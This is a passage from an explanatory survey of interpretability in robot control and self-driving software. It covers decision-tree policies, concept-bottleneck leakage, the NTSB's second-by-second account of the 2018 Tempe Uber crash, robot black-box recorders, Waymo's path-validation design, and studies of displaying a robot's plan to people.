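An engineer can use a tree $T$ fitted to a network $\pi$ in two ways. The first is to leave the network in control, so that $a = \pi(o)$, and use the tree to explain its actions. The tree is then a post-hoc explanation, and it is false whenever it disagrees with the network. The second is to replace the network with the tree, so that $a = T(o)$. The policy is then interpretable by design if the tree is small enough to follow. Where the tree disagrees with the old network, the robot acts differently, but the tree still explains its actions correctly.

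In simplified Pong, the solver found a fault in the tree that the original network did not have, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed that fault to the network, and the repaired tree would not have proved that the network never loses.

The Atari Pong tree could mislead people in a way that is harder to notice. Its inputs describe the ball and the agent's own paddle but leave out the opponent's. The network it copied takes the whole screen as input, and Delfosse and colleagues found that several networks of this type failed when the opponent disappeared. If Bastani and colleagues' network also relied on the opponent's paddle, the tree would almost always predict the network's move correctly but show the wrong reason for it. Nobody has reported testing that network with the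 opponent hidden. This doubt doesn't arise when the tree itself plays, because the opponent's paddle isn't among its inputs.

The two uses also call for different measurements. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree fitted to a network that balances a pole. To test the tree as a description of the network, the researchers checked how closely their outputs matched. Their main measure tested it as a controller, by whether it could balance the pole by itself for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive trials. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fitted trees to the activity of individual neurons and left the networks in control, so all their trees are post-hoc explanations.

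### Overriding a concept to see if the move changes

If the action selector is a neural network, people can't see how the concepts lead to a move, but they can replace a concept and check whether the move changes. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, did this with agents that play Go on a 7-by-7 board. Pravetz sorted a trained network's internal activity into 64 clusters, called each cluster a concept, and trained a new policy that receives only the number of the current concept. In 500 board positions, Pravetz replaced the concept with five others in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 tests.

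The design guarantees that the concept affects the move, because the new policy's only other information about the board is which moves are legal. The 69.4% figure mainly measures how often different concepts lead to different moves.

In a second, more informative experiment, Pravetz made the agent play a random legal move whenever a chosen concept came up. Doing this for concept C16, which occurred in 15.4% of positions, cut the agent's wins from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it for C47, the most common concept at 33.0% of positions, only cut wins to 90.6%. How often an agent uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The opponent was weak, though. Another of Pravetz's agents put every position it met into a single concept and still won 98% of its games.

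Nobody has said what the positions in C16 have in common, so these concepts cause moves without explaining them to a person. The method also failed on Breakout, where the average score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. The right move there depends on where the ball is going, and clusters of still frames don't record that. Many robots also make decisions that depend on motion, so they would need concepts for it, like the speeds and previous positions in SCoBots.

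### Values that carry more than their names

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is *leakage*, where a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose the corridor robot should stop for a person on foot but back away from a person pushing a trolley. Its only concept is "person near", scored from 0 to 1, and engineers train the concept layer and the action selector together. The network can get both the concept and the actions right by outputting 0.8 for a person on foot and 0.95 for a person with a trolley. Both values count as "yes", and the action selector can make the robot back away whenever the value is above 0.9.

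A technician reading this rule would think the robot backs away when it is more certain about the person. Correcting the value would make things worse, because changing 0.8 to 1, the true answer for a person on foot, makes the robot back away. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that human corrections lower a leaky model's accuracy in this way because they contain only the information the concept is supposed to carry.

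*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines *task leakage* as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

$\hat C_i$ is the value the model outputs for concept $i$, $C_i$ is the true value, $Y$ is the correct answer to the task, and $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. If half the people the robot meets have trolleys, knowing that a person is near gives it 0 bits of information about whether to stop or back away, while the leaky value gives it 1 bit, which is enough to determine the correct action. The paper also defines *inter-concept leakage*, in which the value of one concept carries extra information about another.

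Researchers can test for leakage by replacing all the model's concept values with the true ones. If the action selector uses what the concepts mean, its accuracy should stay the same or rise. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and another that shuffles the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage on image recognition, while the older label-free concept bottleneck model leaked strongly.

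A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of model, and the one with almost no leakage predicted its answers from the image instead of from its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one of several remedies, models that pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. The trolley and the person on foot would then both give "yes", so the robot could no longer tell them apart, and the designers could see from its mistakes that a concept was missing. Some information could still leak, because with enough concepts a network could use a wrong "yes" for one of them to signal something else.

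*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes the model during training for retaining image information that the task doesn't need. The paper reports much less leakage and higher accuracy on three image benchmarks. In the trolley example, though, the extra information is useful for the task, so the penalty might not remove it.

SCoBots avoid much of the problem because designers can train the object extractor separately and compute the relations with fixed formulas. Nothing rewards the extractor for encoding information about the best move in an object's position. But the designers then have to include everything the agent needs. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that controlled task leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, but argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

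### Choosing skills on a real robot arm

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested named concepts and a decision tree on a Franka arm. The tree chooses the next skill from a fixed list, such as "open the microwave" or "move the bread to the plate", and a separate neural network carries it out. A language model proposed yes/no concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", and the researchers removed unsuitable ones. A vision-language model then labelled training images, and a small network learned to predict the labels from camera images. When the robot runs, it chooses skills using only this small network and the tree.

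The researchers compared the tree with a vision-language model that chose skills directly, and with a weighted sum of the same concepts. The table shows how far each got through the correct sequence before its first wrong choice, when it also had information from the previous step:

| Task | Vision-language model | Weighted sum | Tree | Questions in tree | Questions per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
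| Storing fruit and snacks | 43.1% | 100% | 94.9% | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 68.0% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Preparing iced cola | 19.6% | 87.3% | 95.1% | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Brewing coffee | 5.5% | 18.2% | 37.1% | 55.4 | 5.8 |

The tree did best on three of the four tasks, and people can read its choices. But these percentages only measure how often the right skill was chosen. When the choice was wrong, the researchers had the arm carry out the correct skill anyway, so the test doesn't show whether the robot could recover from its own mistakes. They report that skills of this kind succeed more than 90% of the time. If each skill succeeded exactly 90% of the time, the arm would complete all nine skills in the cola task in only 39% of attempts. The researchers ran ten episodes of each task except coffee, for which they ran only five.

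In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree selected opening the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting this one value to 1 changed the selection to closing the door. Wen and colleagues find such errors by comparing the path the tree took with the nearest path to the correct skill, which requires knowing the correct skill first.

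A threshold of 0.578 also means that the tree uses more than a plain yes or no, which leaves room for leakage. Rounding would have fixed the bread example, since 0.555 rounds to "yes", but not another case in which an open cabinet door had a value of 0.20. Training also encourages leakage, because it rewards concept values that help predict the right skill. With the best tree depth for each setting, increasing the weight of this reward from 0 to 1 raised the coffee score from 44.0% to 80.4% but lowered the cola score from 90.0% to 75.1%. Wen and colleagues think that too much weight can distort the concepts. They did not measure leakage, so some of the gain on coffee may come from information beyond what the concepts' names describe.

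Unreliable detection is a bigger problem for robots than for SCoBots, which read positions from memory. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. This noticeably harmed play only in Kangaroo, but they tested it only with neural action selectors. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained a concept bottleneck on simulated robot tasks and got an average accuracy of 91.9% per concept. If errors were independent, a choice that depended on four concepts would have all of them right 71% of the time, and one that depended on six would 60% of the time.

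The list of concepts also has to be complete. Delfosse and colleagues say that their objects and relations can't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and Wen and colleagues say that fixed lists of concepts and skills may not scale to more open-ended tasks. A robot can learn its own concepts instead. In *HiMaCon* (2025), learned concepts made a real robot better at cleaning cups, but they had no names, so people still had to work out what they meant.

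Finally, the tree has to be small enough to read. The coffee tree has about 55 questions, but someone can follow the six or so behind a single choice. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes because it has to produce continuous movements. This may be why Wen and colleagues use their tree only to choose between skills. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes ways to cut back a tree after fitting it to a network. *SPOT* (2025) explains that training a good small tree directly is difficult because each change to the tree also changes which situations the robot will face.

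## Self-driving software whose intermediate states can be inspected

A short decision tree can pick a robot arm's next skill, but driving through traffic takes far more computation than anyone could follow question by question. Developers of self-driving cars have often made only some of the steps between the sensors and the steering readable. Their software produces quantities that people can inspect, such as a list of nearby objects and a predicted path for each, though neural networks may compute those quantities.

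The main argument for self-driving software with inspectable intermediate states is safety. Cars that run the same software have the same faults, so one accident is a warning about the whole fleet if engineers can find out what went wrong. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) describes three questions that investigators ask in fields such as aviation: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. Investigators can often answer the first from video and speed records, but the second is harder when the reason lies inside a car's software.

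### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

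The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then predicted where each object would go:

1. It labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal that suited the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of following that lane. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and neither did pedestrians away from a crosswalk.
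3. It combined the goal with the object's previous positions to predict a path.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. Suppose an object is 5 m to the left of the car's path and has moved 0.14 m to the right in the last tenth of a second. At that speed, 1.4 m/s, it will reach the path in about 3.6 seconds. Without the earlier position, the software has the object's location but cannot calculate its speed, so it predicts that the object will stay 5 m from the path.

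The table shows what the software recorded about the woman, who was crossing from the car's left:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Staying still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Staying still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
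| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
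| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, partly because it lost her previous positions when her label changed. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the crash, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to have some history, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

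At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required exceeding Uber's limits on braking (7 m/s²) or on how quickly braking could increase (5 m/s³). In such cases, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently.

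By a rough estimate from these figures, the prediction errors probably mattered more than the one-second delay. The car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking immediately within its limits, it would still have hit her, at about 35 mph instead of 39. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within the same limits, so a correct prediction at that point could have prevented the crash.

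### What investigators learned from labels and paths

The car began to slow about 1.5 seconds before impact because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who had the speed and the video but not the software's record of its plans might have concluded that the car was slowing for the woman, which would have been a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

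The software used named objects and predicted paths that it could record. Without those records, investigators could not have learned when it first detected the pedestrian, how it classified her, what path it predicted for her or when it identified the danger. An error log would not have helped, because the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Extensive testing had not prevented the crash either, although Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

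The recorded labels and paths showed that predictions changed when the label did, but to interpret this, the investigators also needed to know that the software was designed to discard an object's previous positions when its label changed. They relied on Uber for the data too. They could compare the car's speed and movements with data from Volvo's own recorders, but Volvo's collision-avoidance systems were off and had recorded nothing that could confirm how Uber's software labelled the woman.

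The record also does not explain why the software labelled her as it did, because the labels were readable but the process that produced them was not. The NTSB says the software never recognised her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design had not allowed for. This explains the missing prediction better than the missing label, because according to the same report, the software could predict such a crossing if it kept recognising someone as a pedestrian.

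Because Uber knew about the prediction problem, it had something specific to fix. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Uber reported that when it ran the crash's sensor data through the new software, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

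This resembles an intervention test, but Uber had made several changes at once, including some it had already planned. Uber could have tested how much the discarded positions mattered by changing only that rule in the original software and running the data again. The NTSB does not report such a test.

### Causes outside the software

The NTSB decided that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and did not look up until one second before. The NTSB thinks an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

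It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its software, supervised its operators effectively, or prepared for people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

Uber's software automatically switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are optimistic.

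A list of the software's labels and predicted paths would include none of these causes, and even a completely faithful explanation of its decisions would leave out the main cause the NTSB identified. Investigators learned about the operator from a camera facing her, and about Uber's management by examining the company's procedures.

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame, so its investigators must look beyond the decision that immediately preceded a crash. US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

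### A flight recorder for robots

Uber had recorded the software's internal states because it was testing an experimental car, but other robot makers might not keep such records. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots carry a recorder like the ones on aircraft. They call the box "ethical" because they think using robots without one would be irresponsible. "Black box" here means a flight recorder, not a model that nobody can understand.

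*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft standard for a recorder that would store a robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions, with the date and time of each. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the recorder's memory is full, it replaces the oldest records with new ones.

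Winfield and colleagues want the recorder to store the reasons for decisions where possible. Their draft includes a field for a "decision code and reason", but it is optional, as are the fields for camera images, motor commands and most other data about the robot's operation. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and record almost nothing about why its robot acted as it did.

The 2020 study gives a fictional example of how investigators might use the recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home, and her care robot does not call for help. A paramedic later sees the robot moving around, apparently aimlessly. The recorder contains no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection.

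Investigators combine this with other evidence, including a cleaner's account of wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had probably damaged its sensors. For each suspected cause, they ask whether the result would still have happened without it. They conclude that the robot did not cause Rose's fall, but failed to raise the alarm because its sensors were damaged and it depended on the hub. They recommend giving it a backup connection and having it report connection failures to an engineer instead of to Rose.

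In this case, the useful evidence was the robot's connection status and sensor data, and nobody needed to understand a complicated decision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes the stronger claim that if a robot chooses actions through explicit ethical reasoning, a record of that reasoning would show investigators exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is reasonable if the robot works through readable steps, but a recorder cannot produce those steps if the robot doesn't use them.

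A recorder also can't verify that the reasons it receives are faithful. If a separate network generates "A person was in my way" after the corridor robot has stopped because of a reflection, the recorder will store the false explanation with the exact time.

### What a recorder could recover from an end-to-end system

If an end-to-end network had been driving in Tempe, a recorder could have stored the camera images, speed and steering commands, but the network might never have produced a label for the woman or a prediction of where she would go. A driving model that writes out its reasoning would have added sentences to the record, but those sentences might not have affected the car's path.

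If investigators had the exact sensor data and a copy of the network, they could still run it again and recover all its internal activity. They could erase the woman from the images to see whether the planned path changed, as Manalu and colleagues did with objects that driving models had cited. They could also train a probe to detect "pedestrian" in the network's activity, then remove that information to see whether the car's steering or braking changed.

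These experiments might show that the woman had little effect on the network's plan. That would be valuable, but engineers still wouldn't know whether the network had failed to detect her, misclassified her as a sign, or predicted that she would stop. They would need more experiments to find out, whereas investigators in Tempe could largely read the answer from the record.

Even rerunning the network requires more data than the draft standard provides for. The standard has no specific field for a copy of the network or a record of its internal activity, though manufacturers could put other data in a field whose contents they define. Winfield and colleagues also expect recorders to store only a sample of the camera images, in compressed form, and a network could react differently to these than to the originals. If the network starts from random numbers, as π0.5's action expert does, investigators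 would also need those numbers.

In a post for the research institute bidt, Jirotka emphasises that the recorder is useful only as part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. Such an investigation matters even more for an end-to-end system, because someone has to design and run experiments to find the cause.

### How Waymo checks a planned path

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, combines learned internal representations with readable ones. It described this design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025. According to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025), the publication was part of an effort to build trust after Waymo's cars had killed pets in accidents.

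The design has three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar and responds quickly to what is nearby.
- A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire, for example, it can signal that the car should take another route even though the lane is clear.
- A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

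These parts pass learned embeddings to one another, but the system also outputs objects, their attributes, and road features in a form people can read. A separate validation layer on the car checks the planned path.

With $e$ for the embeddings and $c$ for the readable quantities, a simplified version is

$$(e, c) = g(o), \qquad a = h(e, c), \qquad V(a, c) = \text{accept or reject}$$

In Waymo's system, the planner $h$ produces a path $a$, and $V$ checks it. A concept bottleneck would give $h$ only the readable quantities $c$, but Waymo's embeddings can carry other information to the planner, so $c$ doesn't contain everything that might have affected the path.

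Suppose the corridor robot worked this way and had to stay at least 0.5 m from people. If it planned to pass someone at 0.4 m, the check would reject the path, and "0.4 m is less than 0.5 m" would faithfully explain the rejection. If it planned to pass on the left at 0.7 m, the check would accept the path. We would know that the path was far enough away, but not why the robot had gone left instead of right, or whether it had reacted to the person at all.

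Waymo's check may be less readable than this. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company describes the validation layer as a separate system that compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, but says the layer itself uses AI, including reinforcement learning. Waymo hasn't explained how much a rejection depends on fixed rules and how much on learned judgement.

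The check also depends on how accurately the car detects and predicts what is around it. In Tempe, a check that relied on Uber's labels and predicted paths would have accepted the car's plan 2.5 seconds before impact, because the software predicted that the woman would stay in the next lane. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but it doesn't say in its two posts whether the layer would detect a person whom the sensor fusion encoder had missed.

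Readable quantities are also useful before a car goes on the road. Engineers who know which objects are in a test scene can check whether the encoder finds them all, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. They can also use the objects to build simulations. Neither use requires a full explanation of how the car chooses its path.

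### The dispute over end-to-end driving

In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's "safety bar at the scale that we operate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo argued in a post that it is hard to understand how such systems make decisions, and called its validation layer essential.

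Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of driving data and a large head start, and that its criticisms make it harder for newer competitors to gain acceptance. Waymo has tried end-to-end systems and has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so its judgement deserves some weight. But neither the post nor the interview gives results for the systems that fell short.

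Waymo's overall safety record also doesn't show how much the readable quantities and the validation layer contribute. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, but its cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps too. We would need to compare similar cars with and without those two features.

Tesla and the British company Wayve argue for training one network to handle the whole driving task. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the company once used separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found it too difficult to write human values into code. Wayve says a single network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.

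Their strongest technical point is that readable categories can lose information. A programmer might have the software record a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its indicator is on. If a cyclist looks over their shoulder before turning, and the software has no category for this, the planner can't use it. A network that learns its own representation could keep such details if they help it drive.

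Waymo largely agrees. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, so Waymo's system passes learned embeddings between its parts as well as producing readable objects. Although the parts are separate, corrections flow back through all of them during training, so in that sense the system also learns end to end.

The companies' designs may therefore be more alike than their public statements suggest. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the company has released few details about it. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the separate parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a single powerful network. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024 while promoting its approach.

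The Tempe crash gives some support to both sides. Uber's labels and predicted paths helped investigators find the fault, but also contributed to it. The pedestrian, who was walking with a bicycle, didn't fit neatly into any of the labels, and each time the software changed her label, it discarded evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. A network with its own learned representation might have kept that evidence, but it might also have missed her for another reason, which investigators would have found much harder to identify.

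Engineers can combine the two approaches. A car's software can plan with information that has no readable name and still output the objects it detects and the paths it predicts, which people can record and check. It is difficult to ensure that these outputs reflect what the planner uses, since a log could list a pedestrian who had no effect on the plan.

### Crash investigations in 2026

The NTSB has not yet published anything as detailed as the Tempe record for a newer driverless car. As of April 2026, its page on *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases (Tempe and a 2017 crash involving a shuttle in Las Vegas) and two open investigations of Waymo cars.

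A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. No crash occurred. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car then drove past.

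This message is the closest thing to a published internal state in either open case. It shows that the system sent a question about the right hazard, and it points to a human error that video of the car alone would not have revealed. But it doesn't show how the software had labelled the bus, how certain that label was, or what the software would have done after a "Yes". Waymo could test the last of these by replaying the scene with "Yes" as the answer.

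The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) said that other vehicles passing the bus had prompted the car to send its question. The NTSB describes those vehicles passing after the car had stopped, but does not say that they prompted the question. A record of the software's states could show whether they did.

The other open case involves a car that hit a 9-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. She had come out from between stopped vehicles and reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the movements of the child and the car from video, but not when the software detected her, how it labelled her or what path it predicted. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she appeared and braked hard, according to The Robot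 Report. A table like the one from Tempe would let other people check Waymo's account.

The NTSB also released a finding in July about a fatal Tesla crash in Texas. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driver had overridden the car's driving software. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Investigators could establish this from an ordinary record of the pedal, without knowing what the network had computed.

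Waymo's school-bus incidents show why repairs depend on knowing what caused an error. Waymo had blamed software for cars that slowed or stopped for buses and then continued, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after an earlier update. In December, Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that more incidents followed in January and that federal regulators were still investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. If some cars misread the bus and others received a wrong answer from a remote worker, they need different fixes, even though their behavior would look much the same on video.

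## Showing people a robot's plan, and the ethical case for transparency

The investigators of the Tempe crash had months to study Uber's records, but somebody who meets a robot in a corridor has a few seconds and no records, and may not have expected to meet one. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether a live display of a robot's plan helps people in that position.

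### A robot with six drives

Their robot, R5, is a small, cheap tracked vehicle that searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. It runs on a written plan with six *drives*, or goals. Each drive has a priority and a condition that releases it. A released drive takes control from any drive with a lower priority, even halfway through an action. The table lists them from highest priority to lowest:

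| Drive | Released when | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is near an obstacle and enough time has passed | Shuts down for a while to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving without scanning ahead | Starts scanning |
| Detect Human | Something ahead is close and warm | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
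| Emergency Avoid | Its corner sensors pick up an obstacle | Backs away and turns |
| Roam | It is not asleep | Drives around, steering clear of obstacles |

Suppose R5 is roaming and comes up to a visitor's legs. The legs are close and warm, so Detect Human takes over and flashes the lights. This is meant to make the visitor move, which helps the heat sensor confirm that someone is there. If a track jams at that moment, Protect Motors takes over and the robot stops. A visitor who can't see the plan might think R5 had greeted them and then lost interest.

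R5 sends a message over wifi whenever part of its plan starts, succeeds or fails. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a diagram and lights up the active parts. The researchers showed people only the top of the diagram, mainly the drives. Because the messages come from the same planner that selects the actions, the display accurately shows which drive is in control. The names are less reliable, because Detect Human responds to heat, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal could also set it off.

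### What the display taught people

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 online, 23 with the diagram and 22 without. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes, while the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Participants in both experiments then wrote down what they thought the robot was doing and why. One researcher marked the answers without knowing who had seen the display.

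| | Video, no display | Video with display | In person, no display | In person with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy scores in both experiments, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. But people who saw it got little more than half marks on average. Some participants with science or engineering degrees still formed odd theories, for example that R5 was mapping the room and might throw something into a bucket.

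The screen showed the drives' names, so anyone who read "Detect Human" already had much of the answer to what the robot was for. The display is meant to give people that information. But nobody had to predict what R5 would do in a new situation, which would have shown whether they understood how the priorities worked.

The second row of the table shows that asking people whether they understand a robot can be misleading. Of those who watched the video without the display, 68% said they understood the robot's objective, yet the group averaged less than 2 out of 6. Adding the display greatly improved the answers but hardly changed how many people claimed to understand.

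Researchers still often rely on people's own ratings of transparency. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a robot household tasks such as setting a table. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its planned steps than when they saw no plan, and 19 participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand the system. Some compared the steps with what they had asked for and used the difference to word their request better, which suggests that they did understand it. But the rating only measures how well informed people felt. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) lists how to measure people's working understanding of a robot as an open problem.

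A screen is not always practical. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its plan aloud as it ran, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the display did.

### Deception, blame and the chance to object

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers and found four motives for making robots and virtual agents explain themselves: better teaching of robots, more trust, better teamwork, and better decisions by users. In all four, explanations are a way to get better results, so a company could drop them if the results didn't improve. But if the ethical arguments are right, designers owe people an explanation whether or not it makes the robot more useful.

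Wortham and colleagues base their argument against deception on principles that the EPSRC, a British research council, published in 2011. Under the fourth, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". This applies while people are dealing with the robot, so a record that only investigators see cannot satisfy it. The principle also counts against invented rationales like Ehsan and colleagues', since one participant said the robot that gave them felt like a friend.

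Wortham and colleagues expected people who saw the display of R5's plan to describe the robot in less human terms, but online viewers who saw it were more likely to say the robot was thinking than those who didn't. That difference was borderline, and there was no clear difference among people who watched in person. The researchers suggest that viewers were surprised by how much planning it takes to cross a room. If that is what people meant by "thinking", the display had not deceived them. Seeing the plan did not change ratings of the robot's intelligence.

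Another argument is that somebody must answer for the harm a robot does. That requires tracing the harm to a human choice, such as Uber's decision to delay emergency braking by one second. Wortham and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave a more transparent robot less of the credit and blame, and gave the humans involved more. They welcome this shift, but it is an improvement only if the right person gets the blame. A warning on a screen could make an operator look responsible for a fault that the designers left in. A recorder that investigators can read later would be enough for this purpose, so the robot wouldn't have to explain itself to bystanders.

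The argument from objection requires more, because a person needs to know the reason for a decision while somebody can still change it. Suppose the corridor robot keeps blocking a woman in a wheelchair. If it reports only "obstacle detected", she has nothing to dispute. If it reports that it treats anything wider than 60 cm as a trolley and waits for it to pass, she can reply that this is wrong in her case and ask for a different rule. But the robot must actually use the rule it reports. If a second network made the rule up, the building's manager might agree with her and change a setting that has no effect, and the robot would keep blocking her.

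### Causes, purposes and norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, turn these demands into a standard for social robots, which deal with people in shared spaces. They argue that such robots should accurately explain what caused an action, what purpose it served, and which norms or social rules the system took into account. The corridor robot might explain that a person was 0.4 m away, that it was taking post to room 12, and that it must stay at least 0.5 m from people.

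Their example is a patrol robot deployed on a public boardwalk near Los Angeles to advise people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police. The buttons did not call anyone, and the robot carried on with its patrol. Arnold and colleagues suggest that, without being asked, the robot could have stated its role, the rules it followed, and who had the authority to redirect it. The bystander needed to know straight away that this robot could not get help, and a heat map of its camera image would have been useless for that.

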